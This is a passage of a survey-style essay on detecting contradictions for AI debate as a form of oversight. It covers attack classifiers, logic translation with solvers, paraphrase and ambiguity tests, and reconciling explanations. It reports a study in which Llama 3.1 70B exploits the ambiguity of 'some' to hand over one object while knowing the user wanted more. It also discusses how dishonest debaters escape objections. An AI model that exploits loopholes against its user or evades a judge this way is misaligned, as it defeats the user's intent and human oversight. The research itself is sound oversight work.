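Cunningham and colleagues had a related difficulty when they used Claude Haiku to build graphs of European Parliament debates and applied a version of Dung's preferred extensions that allows for support. None of the proposals appeared in any acceptable set of arguments. Many of the attacks on them may have been real, but a method that requires an answer to every attack accepts few arguments when there are many attacks. The researchers found it more informative to give each proposal a numerical score that attacks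 lower and supports raise. This reduces the effect of a single false attack, but also that of a single decisive objection.

Checking fewer pairs can reduce the errors. If each side makes 10 of the 20 arguments and the classifier compares only arguments from opposing sides, it checks 100 pairs. If all 10 conflicts are between the two sides, it still finds 9 of them and raises only 4 or 5 false alarms. But it can no longer catch either side contradicting itself. Letting the debaters nominate pairs would cut the checks much further, but the 5% false-alarm rate would no longer apply, because they would pick the pairs that look worst for their opponents.

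### Whether "attack" can stand in for "contradiction"

Even a perfect attack classifier would flag many pairs that don't contradict each other, including pairs where one argument undercuts the other. In an example from Pirozelli and colleagues, someone infers from a wet lawn that it rained, and the reply is "The sprinkler ran overnight." It could have rained even if the sprinkler ran.

The definitions that researchers give their models explicitly include attacks that don't contradict their targets. Cunningham and colleagues' prompt defines an attack as an argument that "directly contradicts, refutes, or undermines" its target. They sometimes added examples, and in one of them a complaint that something is too costly attacks the claim that "the benefits far outweigh the costs." Both statements could be true if the benefits are large but the people who would have to pay can't afford it.

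In practice, the attack label is sometimes applied even more loosely. One parliamentary proposal asked the European Commission and member states to continue a programme for better regulation and to report on its progress. In the graph of a summary of that debate, the attacks on the proposal included one member's criticism that EU states hesitate over long-term decisions on energy and industry, and another's view that state aid is a form of taxation. Someone could agree with both statements and still vote for the proposal.

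If 71.4% of attacks were contradictions, as in Cabrio and Villata's debates, GPT-4.1's precision of 76% for attacks would become roughly 54% for contradictions. This assumes that the classifier detects attacks that are contradictions as well as it detects other attacks, and that none of its false alarms is a contradiction. The figure would change with the mix of arguments.

An attack classifier will also miss contradictions between arguments on the same side, such as the two arguments for closing the old bridge that gave different opening dates. These misses matter in a debate when a speaker's own arguments are factually inconsistent.

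Cakar and Kristensson used an attack classifier to look for contradictions. They had a team of AI agents write a risk assessment, added facts chosen to contradict particular statements in it, and ran the classifier to see which statements the facts attacked. It found attacks from the planted facts. Because the facts were hand-picked, this demonstration doesn't show how many compatible statements the classifier would also label as attacked if given a longer list of true facts.

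An attack classifier is more promising as a filter. In the debate with 20 arguments, it would reduce 190 pairs to 18, which a separate contradiction test could then examine. That test would remove undercuts and many false alarms, but it couldn't recover real conflicts that the classifier had missed or labelled as support. It would also need to identify the conflicting claims, because the label "attack" doesn't specify whether the target is a premise, a conclusion or the inference between them. Cakar and Kristensson decided against ASPIC+ partly because distinguishing its kinds of attack would have made the classifier's task much harder.

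If a debate instead used the classifier's label to decide whether one argument attacks another, the attack would be stipulated. Bob's objection would count against Alice because the classifier labeled it an attack, even if neither side could point to a claim of hers that the objection denied.

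## Systems that translate arguments into logic before checking them

A logic-based system's output can identify which claims conflict, unlike an attack classifier's label. This is possible because the system translates both arguments into formulas and uses a program called a solver to test whether all the formulas can be true together. The test is exact and gives the same result every time, but a person or a program first has to choose formulas that mean what the debaters meant. The solver removes the need to judge what follows from a set of claims, but translating the arguments still requires most of the judgment about whether two claims conflict.

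### From a sentence to a formula

Feng and Hunter (2024), in *Identification of Entailment and Contradiction Relations for Natural Language Argumentation*, built a system that labels pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. It works in four steps:

1. A language model trained as a parser turns each sentence into a graph called an abstract meaning representation (AMR), which records events, the things involved in them and the role each thing plays.
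2. A program converts the graph into a formula made of simple statements joined by "and" and "not".
3. "Relaxation" methods treat some differently worded statements as equivalent and delete others.
4. A solver tests whether the resulting formulas are consistent.

AMR is designed to give sentences with similar meanings the same graph even if their wording differs. To do this, it omits some information, including verb tense. "The curfew reduced crime" and "The curfew will reduce crime" therefore get the same graph, although someone could believe one and not the other.

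The conversion to logic can also change the meaning. Feng and Hunter's formula for "The boy does not want to go" is

$$\text{want}(w) \land \text{ARG0}(w,b) \land \text{boy}(b) \land \neg(\text{ARG1}(w,g) \land \text{go}(g) \land \text{ARG0}(g,b)).$$

Here $w$ is a desire, $b$ is the boy and $g$ is an act of going. ARG0 marks who does the wanting or going, and ARG1 marks what he wants. The formula means that the boy has a desire that isn't a desire to go. If he wanted nothing, the English sentence would be true and the formula false.

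The system then replaces each simple statement with a letter. If both sentences mention a car, "car" gets the same letter in both, which assumes that the sentences are about the same car. De Marneffe and colleagues made a similar assumption when they labelled contradictions by hand.

Let P be the formula for the first sentence and C the formula for the second. The solver finds a contradiction if P and C can't both be true, and an entailment if P can't be true while C is false. If neither holds, the label is neutral.

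The formulas contain only "and" and "not", so two sentences without negation can never contradict each other. Feng and Hunter give the example of "The boy jumps" and "The boy sleeps". People see a conflict because they know nobody does both at once, but the formulas don't include that knowledge. "Crime rose" and "Crime fell" would also be compatible until someone added a statement that crime can't do both over the same period. In ASPIC+, the user supplies such knowledge through the contrariness function.

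### Looser matching

One relaxation method converts words and phrases into lists of numbers, or vectors, and measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\text{similarity}(v_1, v_2) = \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{\lVert v_1 \rVert \, \lVert v_2 \rVert}$$

If the similarity between two phrases exceeds a threshold, the system treats them as the same statement. In Feng and Hunter's example, a man leans over a pickup truck in the first sentence and touches a truck in the second. The phrases "man leans over" and "man is touching" match because their assumed similarity is 0.7 and the assumed threshold is 0.6. The phrases about the truck also match, so the solver finds an entailment. This result depends on the threshold as well as on the logic, because a man can lean over a truck without touching it.

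The other method, called forgetting, deletes from the first formula any statement that doesn't appear in the second. Feng and Hunter needed it because they sometimes gave the system a written explanation along with the first sentence. Suppose the first sentence is "you are sleeping", the second is "you are walking", and the explanation is "you cannot walk when you sleep on the bed". The solver finds no contradiction, because the first sentence doesn't mention a bed. If the system deletes the bed and a few other details, the solver finds one.

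Some of the details the system drops are important. For example, "The ferry doesn't run on Sundays" can be written in simplified form as ¬(ferry ∧ runs ∧ Sunday), and "The ferry runs" as ferry ∧ runs. These are compatible, but after the system drops "Sunday", the first becomes ¬(ferry ∧ runs) and contradicts the second.

Feng and Hunter tested the system on samples of about 1,500 pairs from several collections. The explanations come from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people explained why each pair had its label. SICK contains sentence pairs that require relatively little background knowledge.

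| Collection | Explanation given | Forgetting | Precision for contradiction | Recall for contradiction | Recall for neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | yes | no | 53.8% | 1.4% | 71.6% |
| e-SNLI | yes | yes | 45.0% | 64.0% | 2.3% |
| e-SNLI | no | yes | 65.2% | 3.0% | 55.4% |
| SICK | none available | yes | 90.6% | 81.0% | 56.0% |
| MultiNLI | none available | yes | 55.2% | 37.4% | 62.9% |

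The percentages imply that the system, with explanations but no forgetting, found 7 real contradictions and raised 6 false alarms. Forgetting increased these to about 291 real contradictions and 356 false alarms. At least 300 of those false alarms were on the 400 neutral pairs in the scored sample. Changing the similarity threshold between 0.5 and 0.8 hardly affected how many contradictions the system found.

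Performance with forgetting is probably worse than reported. Forgetting can make the first formula inconsistent by itself, in which case the solver reports both an entailment and a contradiction. Feng and Hunter left such pairs out of the scores, although a debate judge would still have to rule on them. The excluded pairs include 100 of the 500 neutral pairs in the e-SNLI run with explanations and forgetting.

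Forgetting also achieved little without the explanations, when recall for contradiction was only 3%. The explanations, written by people, often already stated why the two sentences conflict, so the system was checking a conflict that a person had found. A debate could similarly require a debater who alleges a contradiction to state the missing premise, such as "nobody can walk while asleep", which the opponent could then dispute.

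The good result on SICK is probably weak evidence of how the system would do in debate. The system can only find contradictions that involve a negation, so at least 81% of the SICK contradictions must have had one in their formulas. On MultiNLI, which is closer to ordinary prose, the system missed more than 60% of the contradictions. Trained classifiers from 2020 or earlier were more accurate overall on all three collections. But mistakes are easier to find in Feng and Hunter's method. For example, someone who objects to the ruling about the ferry can point out that the word "Sunday" was deleted.

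### Attacks on part of a claim

*Classifying Argumentative Relations Using Logical Mechanisms and Argumentation Schemes* (Jo, Bang and colleagues, 2021) uses a looser kind of logic, called probabilistic soft logic, in which rules can conflict or be partly satisfied. Its hand-written rules, such as "if the statement contradicts the claim, it attacks the claim", take probabilities from trained classifiers as input. The system then looks for the scores for support, attack and neutral that best fit all the rules.

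They observe that an attacking statement often contradicts only a specific part of a claim. For example, the reply "Meat is healthy" conflicts with only the subject of "Vegan diets are healthy". To detect such cases, a program splits each sentence into parts, such as a subject, a relation and an object, and looks for a pair of sentences in which one part conflicts and the others match. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that "meat" contradicts "vegan diets", and 0.95 that each of the other two parts matches, the conflict score is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.72.

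Both sentences about diet could still be true. A rule for partial conflict therefore finds a contrast that may be relevant to the argument, without establishing that either side has said something false. The same is true of the other kinds of attack that Jo and colleagues' rules cover:

| Basis of the attack | Claim | Attacking statement |
|---|---|---|
| Partial factual conflict | Vegan diets are healthy. | Meat is healthy. |
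| Opposite sentiment | Pet keeping is morally justified. | Keeping pets is hazardous and offensive to other people. |
| Causation | Walmart's stock price will rise. | Walmart had low net incomes. |
| Norms and consequences | Humans should stop eating animal meat. | Culinary arts developed over centuries may be lost. |

Jo and colleagues tested the rules on arguments from Kialo, a debate website, without training on the site's support and attack labels. For claims about what someone should do, a classifier that used only entailment and contradiction had an F1 of 30.4% for attack. The full set of rules raised this to 43.6%. Removing the rules on factual consistency lowered the attack F1 to 41.6% but slightly raised the average F1 across all three labels. Removing the rules on norms lowered the average from 52.1% to 49.4%.

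This suggests that many attacks on Kialo don't depend on contradiction, though the contradiction classifier may instead have missed many real conflicts. When Jo and colleagues later trained a language model on labelled arguments, training on entailment and contradiction helped more than training on any other mechanism.

One of the system's errors comes from the ambiguity of the word "equality". The claim is that fourth-wave feminists believe in equality, and the reply is that they believe in equality of outcome, not of opportunity. The system gave a high probability to entailment, which its rules treat as support, but the Kialo label was attack. The reply entails the claim if "equality" means equality of any kind, but contradicts it if the word means equality of opportunity. The rules start from the classifier's probability, so they can't recover a reading that the probability doesn't reflect.

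### Background knowledge in first-order logic

First-order logic can distinguish a claim about one person from a claim about everyone. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (Lalwani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses it to detect fallacies, arguments whose conclusions don't follow from their premises. A language model separates the premises from the conclusion and identifies the people, things and properties they mention. An NLI classifier looks for connections between the properties and adds them as background knowledge. The language model then assembles a formula, and a solver searches for a counterexample.

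In one example, someone meets a tall man who loves cheese and concludes that all tall people like it. The solver finds a counterexample in which John and Jane are both tall but only John likes cheese. A reader can see from this why the argument fails, which is a benefit of formal checking.

Another example starts with a boy jumping on a skateboard and concludes that he is doing a skateboarding trick. The pipeline labels this valid only because the NLI classifier has added the debatable rule that jumping on a skateboard implies doing a trick. The solver then confirms that the conclusion follows from the premise and the rule.

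Lalwani and colleagues tested the pipeline on equal numbers of fallacies and valid arguments, making the valid arguments by joining SNLI pairs labelled "entailment". The scores imply that, in the test with fallacies mostly from quiz websites, the pipeline misclassified about 26% of the valid arguments as fallacies with GPT-4o and about 51% with GPT-4o-mini. Most of these errors must come from the translation or from missing background knowledge, since the solver only determines whether a formula is valid.

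GPT-4o was 96% accurate when it classified the arguments directly, compared with 78% for the pipeline. The pipeline did better when the fallacies came from news articles about climate change, at 80% against 70%. In both tests, the valid arguments came from photograph captions and the fallacies from elsewhere, so a model answering directly may have told them apart by style. Neither test measures how well a system detects conflict between two opposing arguments.

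The same approach could test for a contradiction by checking whether two translated premises are consistent. In the curfew example, let $b$ be the monthly crime rate before the curfew, $d$ the rate during it, and $n$ what the rate would have been without it. Bob's premise that crime rose becomes $d > b$. The result then depends on how the translator formalizes Alice's premise that the curfew reduced crime:

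- If the translation is $d < b$, the solver finds a contradiction.
- If it is $d < n$, the solver finds the premises compatible and can give an example, such as $b = 100$, $d = 110$ and $n = 130$.
- If it is a new symbol such as Reduced(curfew, crime), the solver finds the premises compatible because nothing connects that symbol to the numbers.

Lalwani and colleagues used a type of solver that can have built-in rules for arithmetic, so nobody would have to stipulate that $d < b$ and $d > b$ conflict. But the solver can't determine which formula Alice meant, so the debaters would argue about the translation instead of the proof.

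### Approving a translation

One response is to show people the translation and let them correct it. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a user writes a fact or rule in plain English and a language model proposes a formal version. The user sees the proposal in both English and formal notation, and can accept, revise or reject it. An argumentation program then calculates which conclusions to accept.

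The tool includes a model of *Popov v. Hayashi*, a court case in which two men claimed the same baseball. Under one rule, Hayashi has to return the ball, and under another he doesn't. The tool detects the conflict because both rules use the same symbol, with a negation in one. But it accepts both that Popov has a legitimate claim to the ball and that Hayashi has one. A reader who took "legitimate claim" to mean sole ownership would see a contradiction.

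Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that there is more than one way to formalize a request. The language model may reuse an existing symbol on one run and introduce a new one on another. That choice can determine whether the program finds a conflict, as with "married" and "bachelor" in ASPIC+.

Having the user approve each translation works well when the user wants an accurate model of a case, but a debater would approve whichever translation helps them win. Finalizing each translation before the opponent replies would limit this, but someone would still have to decide whether Alice's and Bob's symbols mean the same thing.

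### Checks on the structure of a graph

Some mistakes in a translation can be detected without understanding the arguments. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, compared a language model with a deterministic validator, a program that applies fixed rules and always gives the same result for the same input. They took complete argument graphs that people had drawn for 112 short texts and inserted errors into copies of them, such as a missing field, a duplicate identifier, a link to a nonexistent statement, or a set of arguments that support each other in a circle.

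The language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, detected 96–100% of each type of error in at least one of three runs. However, it also flagged 11 of the 112 correct, original graphs (9.8%), and its verdict changed between identical runs on 6.2% of the originals. The validator flagged none of the original graphs, and its verdicts on them never changed between runs. It took about a millisecond per graph, while the model took nearly three seconds.

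The validator has a perfect record because its rules define the errors it looks for. It can confirm that a statement in the graph appears in the source text and that every link has a target, but it can't detect whether an arrow marked "attack" should be marked "support", or whether two statements contradict each other. If a debater persuaded the translator into a strained reading, the resulting graph would pass.

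Some of the reviewer's mistakes were about meaning. It objected to 13.8% of the graphs that contained exceptions, which block an inference, and to 5.6% of the others. It sometimes treated an exception as support for the argument. Exceptions correspond to undercuts, so a debate that relied on such a reviewer might have particular trouble with objections to an inference.

Bąba and Chudziak also propose a solver stage, which they haven't built or tested. It would translate each graph into ASPIC+, calculate the grounded extension, and flag the graph if its main claim was defeated or undecided. In a debate, a flag might only mean that the claim's defender was losing. The stage would also use the graph's attacks without checking whether they came from real contradictions.

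### Conflicts that are already formal

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models reason about conflicts that are already explicit. Its 1,440 problems are based on ASPIC+. Almost all of them give the model symbolic premises and rules, and ordinary conflicts are between a symbol and its negation. The model may have to work out which claims to accept, explain why a claim fails, or add premises and rules that would change the result.

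Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model in the test, solved 82.4% of the problems at its highest reasoning setting. It fully solved only 57.5% of the problems about why a claim fails, which required identifying every relevant attack and its type. A language model judging a debate could therefore make mistakes even after someone had correctly identified all the conflicts.

After arguments are translated into logic, an argumentation program can determine the status of each claim. Deveci and colleagues ran their problems through two independently written programs, which agreed on the status of every claim in 11,400 evaluations. Human annotators agree far less often on whether two pieces of prose conflict.

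In one group of ArgGYM problems, the model has to translate an English description into premises, rules and preferences that a program can run. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded on 99.2% of these, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 14.2% at its highest setting. But the descriptions come from sentence templates written to express the formal distinctions, and the model is also told which claims should be accepted under the correct translation. A model translating Alice and Bob's arguments would have neither kind of help.

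Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on new ArgGYM problems. Its success rate on problems it hadn't seen rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. On δ-NLI, which tests whether a model can tell if new evidence written in ordinary language strengthens or weakens an inference, its accuracy rose only from 82.4% to 84.4%, and part of that gain came from giving readable answers more often. The model had less room to improve on δ-NLI, but the small gain gives little reason to expect that training on formal conflicts will teach a model to find conflicts in prose.

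## Experiments in which rewording or added context changes the verdict

The verdict on whether two claims contradict each other can change when someone rewords a claim or adds a sentence of context. This can happen in three ways:

- The meaning stays the same and the detector makes a mistake. It might find a conflict between "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1934", but miss it when the second sentence becomes "1934 was the year the bridge opened".
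- The wording has another reasonable reading. "The curfew reduced crime" contradicts Bob's claim that crime rose on only one reading of "reduced".
- New information makes the claims compatible. A passport that arrives on 14 June rules out entering Bali on 10 June, until we learn that the traveller has a second passport.

A mistake is clearly the detector's fault only when the rewording left the meaning unchanged. In the curfew case, the original verdict was right on one reading, and in the passport case it was reasonable given what the judge knew.

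### When the meaning stays the same

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, measured how much a model's success depends on the wording of a problem. They used 1,000 problems from two tasks. In one, δ-NLI, new information can weaken an inference. For example, learning that a group on a stage is rehearsing makes it less likely that the group has an audience. The other asks which of two events better explains how a short story gets from its beginning to its end. Crowdworkers reworded part of each problem, and the researchers kept 7,782 paraphrases that preserved the right answer.

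Their measure, paraphrastic consistency, is the probability that a model is either right on both of two paraphrases of a problem or wrong on both. If θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, then

$$P_C = \mathbb{E}\left[\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2\right],$$

where the average is over all problems. Suppose a model is 80% accurate. If it gets four fifths of the problems right in every wording and the rest wrong in every wording, its consistency is 1. If it instead gets every problem right in four wordings out of five, its consistency is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The second model would be a worse judge of a debate, because every claim would have some wordings that lead to a wrong ruling.

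RoBERTa, the most accurate model on three of the four sets of problems, had a consistency of 86% to 92% after adjusting for how the researchers had chosen the problems. A consistency of 90% means that two wordings of the same problem give different results one time in ten. On the problems based on photograph captions, RoBERTa's accuracy of 84.6% and consistency of 90.1% imply that wording accounted for about 38% of the variation in whether it was right. Consistency is only useful alongside accuracy, since a simple word-based program was perfectly consistent on the story task but only 52% accurate, little better than guessing.

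These are old models, and neither task uses the label "contradiction". Srikanth and colleagues also allowed paraphrases that add a little information, such as "The man saved 10% with a coupon" for "The man got a discount". The two sentences are equally good reasons to think the man is smiling. But only the coupon version conflicts with "He paid without using a coupon", so a test of contradiction would need stricter paraphrases.

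*Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) sets a stricter condition for NLI models. A rewording counts only if the model under test labels the original and the reworded sentence as entailing each other. If the model then gives the two sentences different labels when paired with the same third sentence, either one of those labels or the equivalence judgment must be wrong.

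Srikanth and colleagues also had language models write paraphrases, and RoBERTa was more consistent on these than on human paraphrases in three of the four sets. The models were given only the sentence to reword, while the crowdworkers could see the whole problem and wrote paraphrases that varied more in vocabulary and structure. A debater can likewise see the whole dispute, so tests with automatic paraphrases may make a detector look more stable than it would be in a debate.

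Newer studies mostly cover general question answering. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded the questions in several tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 28 of 34 models did worse on the reworded questions and one did better. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models are usually more consistent, though gaps remain. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), rewording changed the share of GPT-4.1's answers in each category by less than three percentage points. More individual answers than that could have changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel out.

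*NLI under the Microscope* (2025) describes a way to catch some errors without human labels. The model splits the second text into small separate claims and labels each one. If it labels the whole text a contradiction, it should also label at least one of the claims a contradiction. This check occasionally flags a correct label as an error. For example, if the first text is "Only one of the bridge's two piers has cracked", it contradicts the second text "The north pier and the south pier have cracked", but it is compatible with either half of that sentence alone.

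Rewording the judge's instructions can also change the verdict, even when the claims stay the same. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested several versions of the same instructions, which human annotators had checked for meaning, and found low agreement between the resulting verdicts. No feature of the wording, such as giving the model a role, reliably improved agreement between models. Fixing the instructions before a debate can prevent either side from choosing them, but it doesn't make the rulings correct.

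### When a sentence has another reading

A paraphrase test assumes that the original sentence has a single meaning to preserve. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* that a paraphrase of an ambiguous sentence either keeps the ambiguity or picks one reading. If it picks one, a change in the detector's verdict may be correct.

Their collection, AmbiEnt, contains 1,645 pairs of texts. About 35% are ambiguous and have more than one correct label, with a rewrite of the text for each reading. In one pair, the first text says that many schools have banned a novel because of its explicit language. Nine crowdworkers compared it with the original second text and with the two rewrites:

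| Second text | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| The novel has not been banned in many schools. | 4 | 5 |
| There are many schools where the novel has not been banned. | 9 | 0 |
| It is not the case that the novel has been banned in many schools. | 0 | 9 |

The workers were almost evenly divided on the original and unanimous on each rewrite. Across the ambiguous pairs, kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.67 once the reading was fixed. Showing annotators a photograph as well as its caption had no comparable effect in the study by Riedler and colleagues. In the rewriting experiment, people mostly disagreed because they read a sentence differently. But the researchers had looked for ambiguous pairs, so the result doesn't show how much disagreement a fixed reading would remove in a debate. Linguists also had to write most of the rewrites, and two debaters might insist on different ones.

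The language models of 2023 were poor at finding the different readings on their own. GPT-4's rewrites and labels were correct for 32% of a sample of ambiguous pairs, compared with about 90% for those in AmbiEnt. GPT-4 also gave contradictory answers for 76% of the pairs of readings, affirming that a sentence could have either meaning, but also that it could have only the first and that it could have only the second.

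*Correct-Detect* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on 62 ambiguous AmbiEnt pairs and their unambiguous counterparts. The models flagged between 0 and 21% of the ambiguous pairs, depending on the model and prompt. They were better at spotting ambiguity about which person a pronoun refers to, but often flagged clear sentences too. With one prompt, GPT-4o flagged 99.6% of the ambiguous sentences but answered only 5% of the clear ones correctly. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, with its more sensitive prompt, flagged 84% and answered 36% correctly, while people managed 78% and 77%. Newer models may do better, but a debate would need a detector that both spots ambiguity and recognizes clear sentences, because any debater accused of a contradiction could defend themselves with one that calls everything ambiguous.

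A detector can also serve a less demanding purpose, which is to warn a judge that a claim needs clarifying. Liu and colleagues generated five paraphrases of each of 200 political claims and ran a classifier on them that could give several labels at once. They treated a claim as ambiguous if any paraphrase received more than one label. This caught 88.8% of the claims that fact-checkers had described as ambiguous, including "When President Obama was elected, the market crashed", which suggests that the election caused the crash. Precision was only 12.4%, although the researchers thought many of the apparent false alarms were ambiguities the fact-checkers hadn't mentioned.

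*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes that a model should give several answers to an ambiguous request and state the interpretation behind each. A contradiction detector could do the same. For the novel, it would output "contradiction" if Bob means that few schools have banned it and "neutral" if he means that many haven't. The judge could then ask Bob which he meant. His answer may be strategic, since some models choose readings that suit their goals. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025), Llama 3.1 70B had to keep as many objects as it could while complying with requests. In 318 of the 480 trials where the user asked for "some", it handed over just one object, although it correctly predicted that the user wanted more.

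### When new information reconciles two claims

Chan and colleagues tested whether models could write an explanation that makes two apparently contradictory statements compatible. They used the 195 MultiNLI pairs for which "contradiction" was both the most common human label and the verdict of their judge model, Gemma-4-31B. Thirteen models each wrote a one-sentence explanation for every pair, both with and without reasoning first.

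Let $p$ be the first statement, $h$ the second, $e$ the explanation and $J$ the judge's label. Every pair starts with $J(p, h) = \text{contradiction}$. The explanation has to meet two conditions:

$$\text{effective: } J(p\,;e,\; h) = \text{entailment}, \qquad \text{coherent: } J(p, e) \neq \text{contradiction}.$$

Here $p\,;e$ means the first statement followed by the explanation. An explanation is effective if it makes the second statement follow, coherent if it doesn't conflict with the first, and successful if it is both.

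In the coffee example, $p$ is "Cassie hates coffee" and $h$ is "She buys coffee every day". The first explanation below is from Chan and colleagues. The other two are invented, with the labels a sensible judge would give.

| Explanation | Effective? | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|
| Her daily chore is buying coffee for all her coworkers. | yes | yes |
| She has come to love coffee and buys a cup every morning. | yes | no |
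| Her office is next to a popular café. | no | yes |

The second explanation gets Cassie to the coffee counter by withdrawing the claim that she hates coffee. The third leaves that claim alone but gives her no reason to buy any. An explanation has to add enough to make $h$ follow, and the more it adds, the more likely it is to conflict with $p$. The two conditions therefore pull in different directions, and models can do well on one and badly on the other:

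| Model | Coherent | Effective | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 80.0% | 79.5% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without reasoning | 85.6% | 73.3% | 62.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B, with reasoning | 81.0% | 62.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, with reasoning | 66.2% | 58.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, without reasoning | 90.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Gemma-4-E4B was the most coherent model because it rarely said anything that could conflict with the first statement, but its explanations seldom explained much. The percentages imply that reasoning gave GPT-5.6 Sol 12 more effective explanations and 11 fewer coherent ones, for a net gain of one success. With reasoning, 122 of its 195 explanations succeeded, 33 were effective but contradicted the first statement, 34 were coherent but ineffective, and 6 were neither.

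One pair of statements is about a group of people living in a cave. In the first, they cooked all their food in a single large clay pot, and in the second, they used several clay pots to cook. The judge accepted GPT-5.6 Sol's explanation that they replaced the pot several times as it wore out. Qwen3.5-9B, without reasoning, replied that the pot was probably communal and that the group didn't cook in individual pots. This reply fits the first statement but makes the second harder to believe.

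Adding information can't remove a strict contradiction. If $p$ and $h$ can't both be true, they still can't when $e$ is true as well. A successful explanation therefore either changes how we read one of the statements or shows that the conflict was only a matter of probability. In the second case, the rules of probability limit how likely the explanation can be:

$$P(h \mid p) \;\geq\; P(e \mid p) \times P(h \mid p, e).$$

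Suppose that 5% of people who hate coffee buy it every day, and that everyone whose chore is buying it does so. Then at most 5% of people who hate coffee can have that chore. In general, an explanation that makes an unlikely statement almost certain can't be much more likely than the statement. The judge can still call the explanation coherent, because an uncommon fact doesn't have to conflict with anything.

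The experiment doesn't separate new facts from new readings. In one pair, a speaker says that a man donates much of the material but not everything, and that they buy the rest. The other statement is "He donates all of the material", and 89 of 100 annotators called the pair a contradiction. Chan and colleagues reconcile the two statements by taking "all" to mean everything he has rather than everything the recipients need. This reading requires no new fact about the man, but many judges would consider it strained.

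### How far to trust the success rate

Every pair was contested from the start, because at least one annotator had not seen a contradiction in it. For explanations generated with reasoning, the odds of success fell by about 13% for every extra 10 percentage points of annotators who had seen a contradiction. The decline is gradual, but it makes the 62% a poor estimate for contradictions that nearly everyone accepts. More reasoning didn't appear to help with hard pairs. Outputs twice as long had 44% lower odds of success, even after the researchers controlled for the model and the share of annotators who saw a contradiction.

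A single model judged the main results, but it rarely accepted explanations that reused words from both statements without reconciling them. In the researchers' test, it accepted only 2% of those that GPT-5.6 Terra wrote and 6% of those that people wrote. Almost all were coherent, so most of the rejected explanations failed the effectiveness condition. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged 206 pairs, it was stricter about coherence and usually more lenient about effectiveness, but the overall success rates were similar. Sol's own explanations succeeded about 60% of the time without reasoning and 62% with it.

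The judge model's agreement with people was weaker. Two of the researchers independently assessed 104 explanations and agreed only moderately (kappa 0.43). They gave the same verdict on 79, and the judge model matched them on 65 of those. The reported precision and recall imply that it accepted 21 of the 79, including 9 that both people had rejected. The sample was small and covered all 13 models, so it doesn't give an error rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. The people also had to decide whether an explanation was plausible, while the judge model only checked that it didn't contradict the first statement, so it could easily accept an explanation that people would reject as implausible.

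### A debater accused of contradiction

Suppose Alice says in her opening statement that the cave dwellers cooked everything in one clay pot, and later that they used several. Bob accuses her of contradicting herself. If she replies that they replaced the pot when it wore out, she answers the accusation by showing that both statements could be true, even though she hasn't shown that they ever replaced a pot. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same explanation from the two sentences alone.

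On pairs like those in the experiment, accused debaters could probably reconcile their statements more than 62% of the time, because Alice only needs to make hers compatible, while Chan and colleagues required the second statement to follow from the first and the explanation. An honest debater who knows about the replacement pots and a dishonest one who has just invented them would give the same answer, so a good reconciliation is weak evidence of honesty. Failing to find one doesn't prove a lie either, since even the best model failed on more than a third of these pairs.

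But Alice's explanation is now part of her case. Bob can ask for evidence that anyone replaced a pot, and the judge can check the claim against everything else she has said. The experiment checked each explanation against only one sentence. If Alice said earlier that the group stayed in the cave for just a week, the pot had little time to wear out. This partly restores the liar's disadvantage, because each repair to a false story adds another claim that has to be consistent with the rest. Alice can reduce the risk by choosing an explanation that nobody in the debate can check.

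Explanations have a different effect when the alleged contradiction is between opponents. If Bob objects that crime rose after the curfew, Alice can accept his figures and reply that crime would have risen even more without the curfew. Their claims are now compatible, so under a rule that admits only contradictions, Bob's objection no longer counts. Alice gains from this reply even if she has no evidence for it.

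The judge then has to decide who bears the burden of proof. If explanations stand until someone refutes them, a resourceful debater can get rid of many objections with unsupported claims. If explanations need evidence first, an honest debater will sometimes lose because the true explanation is hard to prove.

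## Debate experiments with ambiguous claims and cross-examination

When people at OpenAI debated physics questions in 2019, the dishonest debater could often escape an objection by changing what an ambiguous phrase meant. The researchers introduced a kind of cross-examination that makes debaters settle their meaning before they know which step the opponent will challenge. They thought it helped but gave no success rate. Cross-examination also still needs a judge who can tell when two answers conflict. Experiments with model debaters in 2025 and 2026 measure how often the judge picks the right final answer, which is only indirect evidence of how well the judge can spot such conflicts.

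### Physics debates between people

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between two people who understood a physics question, in front of a judge who didn't. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The debaters stood in for AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One of them asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.)

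At first, the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. These debates didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended to misunderstand them. In a debate about an iceberg, for example, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the ice's density varied. The opponent asked what "the density varying" meant, then added a new question to take control of the discussion.

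The researchers then tried a stricter format, called recursion, in which each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim:

1. Each debater supports their position with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters in total.
2. Each debater raises objections to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
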